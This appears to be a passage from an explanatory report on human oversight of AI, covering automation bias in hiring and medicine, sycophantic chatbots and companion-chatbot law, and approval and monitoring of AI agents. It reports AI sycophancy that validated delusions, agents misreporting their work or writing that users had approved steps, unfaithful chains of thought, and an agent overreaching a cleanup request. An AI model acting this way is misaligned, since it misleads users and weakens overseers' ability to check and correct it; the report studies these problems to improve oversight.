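Blind deference does not explain this well, because even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. They overrode the AI so often that they earned no more than people without it, although following it would have paid most of them better. But their overrides did not target the discriminatory advice, and their stated preferences affected their choices just as much with an AI as without one.

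Under the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out, the professionals had causal power and could see what was wrong, but they seem to have lacked a clear intention to prevent discrimination. In follow-up interviews, 13 of them said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They wanted guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether earlier decisions had turned out well. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the work, concludes that individual oversight must be part of a wider system with clear guidelines, continuous monitoring, and data that show decision-makers their own possible biases.

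The experiment provides limited evidence about explanations. Everyone who had an AI also had the grades, so the results cannot show whether people would have done better or worse without the grades. Adding up numbers is also a poor substitute for a job, and some participants objected to the choice of characteristics.

Human review does better in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of gender bias in recruiting. On a fairness score where higher is better, the AI's recommendations reached at most 0.699. Recruiters' picks from those recommendations scored 0.791, so the recruiters had corrected some of the bias. When recruiters searched without recommendations, the score was 0.813. The highest scores may come from manual searches that recruiters made after going through the AI's list. Both studies suggest that reviewers start from what the system shows them, but in this one the recruiters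 closed much of the gap between the AI's score and the score without recommendations.

Discrimination also makes overreliance harder to define. The calculation with 100 cases requires a correct answer for each case, and in hiring there may not be one. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that overseers who protect fundamental rights are not bound by the provider's statistical measure of fairness and have to consider EU non-discrimination law, which depends heavily on context and judges' assessments. If two careful lawyers would disagree about whether a shortlist is discriminatory, nobody can say with confidence that the recruiter who accepted it relied on the system too much.

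### Whether reviewers lose their skills

The experiments so far have lasted minutes or hours, but overseers work with a system for years. If they lose the ability to do the task themselves, they also lose the knowledge they need to spot errors.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a summary for gastroenterologists, reports that the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

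Doctors who get used to a marker on the screen may search less actively, and Zhou mentions a study in which doctors' eyes moved over less of the image when the software was on. But the Polish study compared two periods without assigning anyone at random. The patients differed somewhat between the periods, and although the researchers adjusted for this, other differences may remain. The researchers also did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation and calls the result an early signal.

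A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

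| | Before | With the software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. The design is stronger for this purpose because the researchers planned it in advance and compared each doctor with their own earlier results. But the trial is small, and the estimate for the experienced doctors is uncertain enough to be consistent with a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

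An editorial about a separate study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also calls that study a reassuring signal. Loss of skill is a reasonable worry, but current evidence has not established that it happens. A hospital can monitor for it cheaply by having doctors do some examinations without the software and recording the results.

Overreliance is also a concern when people write and reason with the help of language models. Zhou cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers recorded people's brain activity as they wrote essays for a school admission test. Those who used ChatGPT showed the lowest engagement. Engagement here measures effort during the task, not how many wrong statements the writers accepted or whether they later wrote worse without help.

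Overreliance is also harder to measure in a text than in a maze. A drafted letter might contain 20 statements, two of them false, and a reviewer who corrects one has neither accepted nor rejected the whole output, so researchers would have to count individual statements. The explanation usually comes from the same model in the same fluent prose, so a reader can't check it the way they could check a highlighted path against a maze's walls. If the explanation cites a document the reader can open, checking becomes much easier, and the cost-benefit account would predict less overreliance.

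### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Results like these led Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy, to reject human oversight as the main safeguard for government algorithms. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for it. Green argues from the evidence that people cannot do what the policies require. The policies therefore do harm, because they make it acceptable to use flawed or controversial algorithms on the assumption that someone will catch the errors. Agencies and their suppliers get a false sense of security, and when something goes wrong they can blame the official who approved the output.

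Green proposes shifting the burden from individual reviewers to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all for a given decision and provide evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could proceed only with approval.

Defenders of oversight reply that most failures come from poor design, so a clerk with 30 seconds per case and no training is not a fair test of human review. Gaube and colleagues accept much of the criticism of oversight. They write that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. They recommend choosing and training suitable overseers, giving them tools that show relevant risks, and providing enough time, clear responsibilities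 and real authority.

The experiments support this reply in part. Overreliance fell when people had to think before seeing the output, when errors were easy to see, and when a correct answer paid more. People also improved on the AI's performance when they were already better at the task. Green's first step is therefore too strong if it means that people cannot oversee AI at all.

The evidence for the individual remedies is uneven, however. Better design has the most support, but even the forcing designs left people accepting nearly half of the AI's errors. Training has less support. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which interventions at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about their biases did. The AI Act requires overseers to be aware of automation bias, but this research is a reason to doubt that a course on it will achieve much alone.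 The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had the authority to reject any recommendation and often did, but the discrimination continued.

Green's second step requires only that organisations can claim to have oversight without showing that it works, even if it sometimes does. At present they mostly can, and Green has the stronger argument on this point. Review succeeds under specific conditions, and an organisation that relies on a reviewer should have to show that it meets them. It could test reviewers with planted errors and report both overreliance and underreliance. Gaube and colleagues would probably not object, since they also judge oversight by whether it reduces harm.

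Requiring public approval for every algorithm would be slow, and Green designed the proposal for government, so it does not transfer easily to a bank or a private employer. A justification written in advance also goes out of date when the software, the staff or the cases change, and somebody still has to notice that and stop the system. Reviewing individual outputs may be a weak safeguard against frequent, subtle errors, but even institutions that gave it up would need people to oversee the system as a whole.

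### Explanations as a tool for reviewers

An explanation may help people oversee an AI system, but deployers have to test whether it does for each task, and providing one should not count as evidence that oversight works. They can test this by planting errors in the outputs, then giving one group of reviewers the outputs with explanations and another group the outputs alone. If the explanations make reviewers accept more outputs, whether right or wrong, they have increased trust without helping reviewers tell the two apart. Langer and colleagues caution that one such study is rarely enough for a reliable conclusion, so smaller organisations will have to rely partly on pooled research.

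Before paying for a test, a deployer can check whether the explanation lets a reviewer compare the output with something outside the model. In the hiring example, a button that plays the recording where the transcript looks garbled would let the recruiter do this. A chart showing that "communication skills" lowered the rating by 12 points would not, because the recruiter cannot tell whether that reduction is justified.

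The experiments suggest that the clerk should not always see the reasons for a score straight away, but they don't weaken the applicant's claim to an explanation. A bank could have the clerk make a provisional decision from the application alone, then show the clerk the score and its reasons, and record whether the clerk changed their mind. This would take longer, and the clerks would probably dislike it.

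## User autonomy in chatbots and AI companions

Human agency is the requirement that matters most to a woman who asks a chatbot whether to stop speaking to her sister. There is usually no formal decision to review and no assigned overseer. The AI Act's rules on human oversight do not normally apply, since an ordinary chatbot is not a high-risk system. Nobody tests how far she depends on the chatbot, the way a bank can test how far its clerks depend on a credit score.

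The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27 percent of American adults who use the internet interact socially with chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

### How a chatbot can weaken a user's judgement

Suppose the woman uses a companion chatbot, a program that acts as a friend or partner. It has a name, refers back to last week's conversation and writes that it was worried about her. People can respond socially to a program even when they know it is software, so she may give its advice some of the weight she would give a friend's.

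Suppose a user is unsure what to think after a quarrel with her sister and describes it to a chatbot. If the chatbot assures her that her sister is toxic, it replaces her doubt with a judgment based only on her side of the story. This is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy.

Other features prolong use. Notifications bring users back, and a chatbot's memory of them makes it harder to switch to another. In 2025, the California State Assembly considered a bill that also addressed rewards given at unpredictable intervals, the technique that keeps people playing slot machines.

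A user may gradually hand over her own judgement to a chatbot. She might first ask how to word a message, later ask whether to send it, and finally ask whether her sister deserves forgiveness. The chatbot may well write better messages than she does, but it doesn't know better than she does what she values.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

Sycophancy can develop without anyone intending it. Developers train a chatbot partly by scoring its answers and making it more likely to give the kinds that score well. For an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. ChatGPT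 had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Say the main score gives a candid answer 0.7 and an agreeable one 0.5, while users approve of the candid answer 60 percent of the time and the agreeable one 80 percent. If user approval makes up a share *w* of the total, the totals are:

Candid = 0.7(1 − *w*) + 0.6*w*

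Agreeable = 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.8*w*

The two are equal at *w* = 0.5. Training favours candour below that point and flattery above it. Several small changes could each look harmless but together push *w* above 0.5. This resembles OpenAI's explanation that the combined changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's tests before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. It has since promised to block releases over sycophancy even when user ratings are favourable.

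This is strong evidence that user approval is a poor measure of whether a chatbot respects users' judgement. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. The company also did not say how many people acted on the bad advice.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such effects in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Several of them work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person holds false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not authentically their own, or acts against their values.

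The definition helps clarify when dependence is "undue". Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS has lost a skill, but still chooses where to go. Sharma and colleagues also accept deferring to an adviser, as long as it does not lead to one of those three outcomes.

A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each type of distortion. The researchers read summaries of grouped conversations, which protected users' privacy.

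The most common severe type was potential for distorted beliefs, found in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases among them. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software development.

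Sycophantic validation was the most common way beliefs became distorted. In some conversations, Claude answered elaborate stories of surveillance and persecution with words like "CONFIRMED". Users usually asked for validation and built on each reply. Other users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word and tell them how many hours to wait before sending them. Some later regretted this and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

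Conversations with moderate or severe potential also received more thumbs-up ratings than average. This fits OpenAI's experience, although Sharma and colleagues add that people may simply have a lasting wish to defer.

The researchers found signs of actual distortion less often, in 0.048 percent of conversations for beliefs and 0.018 percent for actions. They consider these figures a lower bound, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to tell it so. The number of severe ratings, however, could be too high. In a validation test, more than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure treats a "moderate" rating and a "severe" one as agreeing. If the process wrongly rated even one conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about 750 of the roughly 1,140 severe cases.

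The study also cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. A user who believes that neighbours are spying on them may already have believed it for years. Moderate and severe cases became more common in users' feedback during 2025, but different people may have been giving feedback, and the researchers do not attribute the rise to any model. Anthropic says AI's influence in such personal matters is helpful in the vast majority of cases.

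### Loneliness and AI companions

Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 68 percent had asked AI for advice and 33 percent had used it as a companion. About 93 percent of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those with an AI companion also had human friends. Almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12 percent in Poland.

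In Gallup's survey, people who used AI as a friend were lonelier. The survey questioned people only once, so there are at least three possible explanations: lonely people turn to AI, AI makes people lonelier, or something else, such as moving to a new city, leads to both. Gallup's researchers say they cannot tell which is right.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. According to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026), the researchers also recorded major life events and found that talking to a chatbot did not make people less lonely. The article's headline makes the stronger claim that it will make them lonelier. Following people over time can show whether chatbot use comes before loneliness, but the people who chose to use chatbots may still have differed from the others in ways the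 researchers did not record.

The same problem affects a Stanford study of more than 1,000 users of Character.AI, where people design characters and talk to them. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) reports poor well-being among users with few social contacts. Those users might have felt even worse without the characters.

A randomized trial comparing companion use with another activity, such as keeping a diary, would give better evidence of cause and effect. But nobody could ethically try to make vulnerable teenagers dependent on a chatbot, so the most serious harms will probably have to be judged from records and individual cases. The surveys so far justify concern about lonely users, but they don't show that companions made them lonely.

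### What European law requires

Two articles of the AI Act protect chatbot users directly. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban covers only techniques that meet all of these conditions:

- They aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
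- They lead someone to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. It also applies only where there is material distortion of behaviour and significant harm. Companies that break either ban risk fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

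A companion that told a 13-year-old to hide self-harm from their parents could well fall under these bans. The woman who cut off her sister would have a much harder case, because she would need to show that she would otherwise have stayed in touch and that the break did her significant harm. A company could also argue that flattery its model learned in training was not "purposefully" manipulative. Loneliness is not on the list of vulnerabilities, so the second ban might not protect a lonely adult with a good job.

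Article 50, applicable since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design chatbots so that people learn, no later than their first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI system. A provider can omit the notice if a reasonably well-informed, observant person would find it obvious that the chatbot is an AI system. An app that advertises "your AI girlfriend" may therefore need no notice. Article 50 prevents providers from passing a chatbot off as a person, but it does not limit flattery, notifications or conversation length.

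### California's two laws

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Bots used only for customer service or similar business purposes are exempt. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might take it for a human. They must also have a published protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which includes referring users in danger to a crisis line. If they know a user is a minor, they must by default remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

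An earlier version did more to protect human agency. It required reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals. The final text dropped both requirements, leaving adults with few protections beyond disclosure and the suicide protocol.

A second law, Adam's Law, signed on 10 September 2026, restores some of what lawmakers dropped, but only for children. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supports it. The law's text, on GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) page, limits users under 18 to one hour per session and two hours a day by default, and turns off notifications and most memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these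 settings.

Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from telling a child that it has feelings, simulating romantic interest, discouraging breaks, flattering excessively or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. Independent auditors will check compliance. Families can also sue over several kinds of violation, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*.

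| Mechanism | EU AI Act | SB 243, all users | Adam's Law, children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like presentation | Disclosure unless obvious | Disclosure if a reasonable person would be misled | Repeated notices; no claims to be human or have feelings |
| Sycophancy | Only if it amounts to banned manipulation | No specific rule | No excessive praise or flattery |
| Features that prolong use | Only if they amount to banned manipulation | No specific rule | Time limits; notifications and most memory off by default |
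| Handing over judgement | Only if it results from banned manipulation | No specific rule | No encouragement to rely on it for emotional support |

The main duties of Adam's Law start on 1 July 2027. The law also deletes the earlier law's special duties towards users known to be minors, including the three-hour reminder. Most Californian laws take effect on 1 January of the following year. If the deletion does too, then for the first half of 2027 minors could have neither the reminder nor the time limits that replace it.

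### What disclosure did not settle at Character.AI

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. That year, Kevin Roose reported in the *New York Times* that Setzer knew the character was not a real person. A message above the chats reminded users that everything the characters said was made up. Setzer became deeply attached to the chatbot even though he had the basic information that disclosure rules are meant to provide.

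His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in October 2024. She alleged that it had designed its characters to seem human and to keep children attached, and other families brought similar cases. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. That autumn, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s, and in January 2026 the company and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. No jury therefore decided whether the product's design had caused her son's death. A suicide usually has several causes, and one case cannot establish how often chatbots contribute, but this one does show that users are not necessarily safe just because they know they are talking to a machine.

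Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The lawsuits came first, but that does not prove they caused it. The bankruptcy also raised the question of who would get the users' conversations, which a notice about artificial characters could not resolve. TechSpot reported in November that 42 state attorneys general had objected to the sale of those conversations. In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than 32 million dollars, subject to court approval. When it announced the result, Character.AI said that user data would move to the new owner, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

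An adult who told a chatbot character about an affair or an illness may have fully understood that they were talking to an AI, but they could hardly have known who would own those messages two years later.

### Why explanations and stop buttons help so little

Every chatbot user can stop the conversation by closing the app. In the terms that Sterz and colleagues use for overseers, users have causal power but may lack self-control or any wish to stop. A person who finds the conversation comforting sees no reason to stop. Overreliance is also even harder to notice here than in professional work, because users don't later get a correct answer to compare with the chatbot's.

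Explanations have a similar weakness. If the woman asks why the chatbot called her sister toxic, it can produce five fluent reasons, all drawn from her own account. She then has more arguments for a conclusion she had already half reached. A short reminder that the chatbot has only her side of the story would help her more than a detailed explanation of its answer.

The more useful measures change the product or its defaults. Limits on engagement features are the most direct. Under the 2025 law, a 15-year-old who chats for two hours and fifty minutes every evening might never see the reminder to take a break, whereas the new law's default setting would end the session after an hour. But the daily limit covers only one operator's chatbots, so after two hours the teenager could switch to a competitor's.

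Chatbots could help users make personal judgements by prompting them to reflect. Before drafting a message that ends a user's relationship with a sister, a chatbot could ask what the user hopes will happen next, or how the sister would describe the quarrel. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, designs that made people think first reduced overreliance on AI, but the task had right answers, so a developer would have to test whether such designs have the same benefit for personal questions.

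Developers can test for flattery. They could invent 100 quarrels and describe each one to the chatbot in two separate conversations, once from each side, using the same facts. If the chatbot supports the speaker in 90 of the first conversations and 90 of the second, it has supported both sides in at least 80 of the quarrels. Providers can do this kind of oversight better than individual users can. Once OpenAI had recognised the problem, it was able to withdraw its update for everyone within days.

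Age protections depend on knowing who is a child. Adam's Law lets operators either determine users' ages or apply most of the children's protections to everyone. The second option avoids age checks, but adults who wanted to lift the time limits would have to show that they are adults.

For exit to be easy, users should be able to close the window, turn off notifications, leave without receiving pleas to stay from the character, and delete their conversations before a company sells them. Someone who has talked to a character every day for a year may also need notice before it disappears.

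### When protection becomes paternalism

Critics can object that such rules replace a company's influence with a government's. Human agency is supposed to protect people's choices, including an adult's choice to enjoy a flattering companion. A law against encouraging emotional reliance might deprive a housebound widower of the most pleasant part of his day. Young people can lose something too. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed a separate Californian law on social media, signed on the same day as Adam's Law, because it would cut young people off from "essential information and experiences". A gay teenager with hostile parents might make the same objection to a chatbot whose settings only those parents can change.

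One reply is that companies already heavily influence users' choices. A company that trains a model on approval ratings and sends notifications at bedtime shapes how its users tend to behave, and if those features are off by default, an adult can still turn them on. Another reply is to judge dependence by the user's own standards. Sharma and colleagues argue that an AI that substitutes its own values for the user's can disempower them, however well intended. The same objection applies to a chatbot that lectures people about spending too much time with it. By the user's own standards, dependence has harmed the user who wrote "it wasn't me" but not the widower who values his companion and would choose it again.

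These replies support disclosure, reflection prompts that people can skip, and defaults that adults can change. They do not justify fixed time limits for adults, who may have good reasons to talk for three hours. The case for firm limits is stronger for children, because their judgement is still developing and they are less able to recognise a design that exploits them, but it is weaker for a 17-year-old than for a 9-year-old. Adam's Law reflects this in small ways. For instance, it lets those aged 16 and over continue stored conversations, and it does not require an alert to a parent in a crisis if the alert could put the child at risk of serious harm. But if a teenager's account is not linked to a parent's, the default settings stay in place until the teenager turns 18.

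## Approving and stopping AI agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps using tools, such as a web browser, a payment card or a program that runs code. The user gives it a goal and some of her authority, and the agent chooses the steps. If a chatbot drafts a message ending a user's relationship with her sister, she has to send it herself, whereas an agent with access to her phone could send it for her.

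A chatbot's wrong answer does no harm until somebody acts on it, but an agent may have acted before anyone checks. The user is often the only person who can notice the mistake. Several people at a bank can catch a bad credit decision, but when an agent books a holiday for a private customer, nobody except the customer checks the booking. The AI Act does not require the customer to assign an overseer, because she is not a deployer.

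Delegation also affects human agency, because an agent settles questions that the user may not know exist. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser. The agent, rather than the user, made two reasonable but opposite assumptions about where the user lived. It consistently assumed that the user lived in Washington State when it looked up prices for a children's museum in Seattle, but consistently assumed the opposite for the city's aquarium, where claiming residency meant ticking a box.

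### From the first instruction to the last correction

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers who work with agents. They found at least four kinds of oversight: setting controls in advance, planning together with the agent, monitoring it in real time and reviewing its work afterwards. The first two can take place before the agent acts.

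An office manager wants an agent to order 20 chairs for at most 3,000 euros, cancel an earlier order and email the staff a delivery date. She first decides what the agent may do. A goal is different from a permission, and an agent causes problems when it confuses the two. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user asks a coding agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of some software. The agent tries to delete the versions on a shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The agent can delete both, and the request does not make clear which ones it covers.

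The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), therefore recommends enforcing important limits in the software around the agent instead of relying on instructions. For the office manager, a payment card with a 3,000-euro limit is safer than an instruction not to overspend.

A person can approve an agent's whole plan or a single action. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends both a preview of the plan before anything consequential happens and a confirmation when the next step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's usual scope. The preview might show the manager that the agent intends to cancel the old order before finding new chairs. She would be unlikely to notice this from a later request to approve the cancellation, because she asked for the order to be cancelled.

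While the agent works, she can watch its progress and interrupt it. But if she stops it between the cancellation and the new order, the office will have no chairs on the way. She needs to see which steps the agent has finished and be able to take over the rest.

The last control is undoing what the agent did. She can probably return the chairs, but she can't unsend the email, only send a correction. Programmers can easily reverse most edits because version control keeps earlier copies of their files. But someone still has to notice the mistake while it can be reversed.

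### Why approving everything leads to routine clicking

If an AI agent asks for permission at every step, which seems the most cautious design, most people will probably stop reading the requests after a few hundred harmless ones. Suppose a developer's agent takes 1,000 actions in a day, five of them harmful. Checking each action properly takes 30 seconds, or eight hours and 20 minutes in total, so the developer might as well have done the work without the agent. Clicking "yes" without checking takes two seconds per action, or 33 minutes in total, and is the right answer 995 times.

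Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that 0.8 percent of the actions taken by agents using its models were irreversible. At that rate, eight of the developer's 1,000 actions would be irreversible, and spending two minutes on each of the eight would take 16 minutes.

Asking for approval less often can also stop more harmful actions. Suppose there are five harmful actions a day, and the tired developer who sees all 1,000 requests notices one in 20. That developer stops one every four days. If four of the five are among the eight irreversible actions, and a rested developer catches three quarters of those four, the selective design stops three a day. The fifth harmful action goes through without a request, so this design depends on being able to reverse it later.

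IMDA recommends requiring approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions such as payments and permanent deletion, and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as normal. Users may add their own limits. One of IMDA's case studies is CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent. By default, it can read files freely but needs approval to edit them, which lasts for one session. Approval to run a command can last for a whole project. Such standing approvals greatly reduce clicking, but they cover commands that nobody has seen yet. CodeBuddy can therefore request approval again if a later command resembles an approved one but looks riskier.

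The hard part is deciding which actions count as costly or irreversible. An agent that needs approval for purchases above 100 euros could spend 3,000 euros in 40 purchases of 75 euros each without asking once, so the rule should also limit total spending. Publishing a file by mistake can be irreversible, because deleting the file does not remove copies that other people have made.

### How people supervise agents

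Anthropic's February 2026 study of its coding agent, Claude Code, found that as users gain experience, they more often let the agent run without approving individual actions, but also interrupt it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run this way in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for those who had reached 750 sessions. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5 percent of turns (stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping), while experienced users did so in about 9 percent.

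Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. That is plausible, but the figures could have other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, in which more goes wrong. People who persist for 750 sessions may always have differed from those who gave up. Many interruptions also have little to do with risk. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent), and another 17 percent of interruptions came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive.

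A user also has to be present to interrupt an agent. Half of all turns lasted no more than about 45 seconds, which a user can easily sit through. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the length of the longest 0.1 percent of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long.

The agent can make up for some of this by stopping to ask. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches, which returns a decision to the user. However, an agent can only ask about choices it recognizes, so one that assumes the user lives in a particular place will not ask where they live.

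Later data on approvals are less reassuring. By August 2026, users were approving 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They had switched the requests off from the start in a quarter of interactive sessions. The high approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness, since most of the actions were probably safe. But when the agent presented a whole plan, users rejected it 39 percent of the time. A plan appears once, in plain language, and users can compare it with what they wanted. Some of those rejections must reflect taste more than danger, but they show that people read the plans before answering.

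To find out what people miss, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary request on screen with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

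The testers had less at stake than people working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful. Anthropic was also arguing for its automated check, which it made the default for many customers that month. But the refusal rate was only 5 percent, so real users could be several times as careful and still approve most dangerous commands. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

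Reviewing finished work is difficult too. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. The participants knew that passing these checks did not guarantee correct code, but they found and fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases. When they missed it, they rated their confidence in the result four or five out of five 79 percent of the time. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not.

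Knowledge of the programming language helped. Beginners resolved 17 percent of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57 percent, though each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so Anthropic's experienced users may have become better at working with the agent without becoming better at finding its mistakes.

Participants seemed more alert just after a visible failure. They caught a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task came straight after one in which the checks had failed, but in only one of 11 when they had completed a faultless task in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an alarming incident will not keep users careful for long.

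### An agent's account of its own work

A user who returns after 45 minutes will usually start with the agent's summary. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant was ordering food through Magentic-UI. The agent reported in its running commentary that it had put three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart on the restaurant's website contained two.

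Looking at the cart would have shown what the agent had done wrong. An agent's account of why it did something is harder to check. Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This reasoning is "faithful" if it describes what led to the action. Researchers can test this by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer but does not appear in the written reasoning, the reasoning has left out a cause. IMDA warns that a chain of thought may not faithfully explain an agent's actions, and cites Anthropic's research on reasoning models, whose written reasoning does not always include what influenced them.

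An unfaithful explanation can still persuade a person or machine judging an agent's actions. Anthropic designed its automated check to read the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's comments, because an agent might falsely write that the user had already approved a step. When the developers let the check also read the comments and the results returned by the agent's tools, it became worse at recognising actions that users had not authorised. They added both inputs at once, so the comments may not be the only cause.

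Better presentation does not solve the problem either. In their final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people a display that listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements of each task, with a green tick beside each requirement the agent judged it had met. Requirements that the agent wrongly considered met therefore got ticks too. People took 230 seconds on average to spot a wrong result, compared with 271 with the ordinary display. But overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77 percent compared with 73. When people accepted a wrong result, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of seven instead of 3.6.

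For human oversight, it is safer to start from records that the agent does not write itself:

| Record | What it can show | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's stated reasons | A possible explanation, and assumptions worth checking | May leave out what actually led to the action |
| The agent's summary of its work | Which steps to look at first | May be wrong or omit a step |
| A log kept by the surrounding software | Which commands the agent ran, when, and with whose permission | Long and technical; does not give reasons |
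| The result itself, such as a cart or bank statement | What actually changed | May come too late to prevent harm |

A log is only useful if someone can find the important entries. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents AgentMonBench, a benchmark that tests whether monitors can identify consequential choices an agent did not bring to the user's attention and point to the evidence. One example of such a choice is an assumption the agent made when its instructions were incomplete. If monitors can do this, a user could check five or six entries instead of several hundred.

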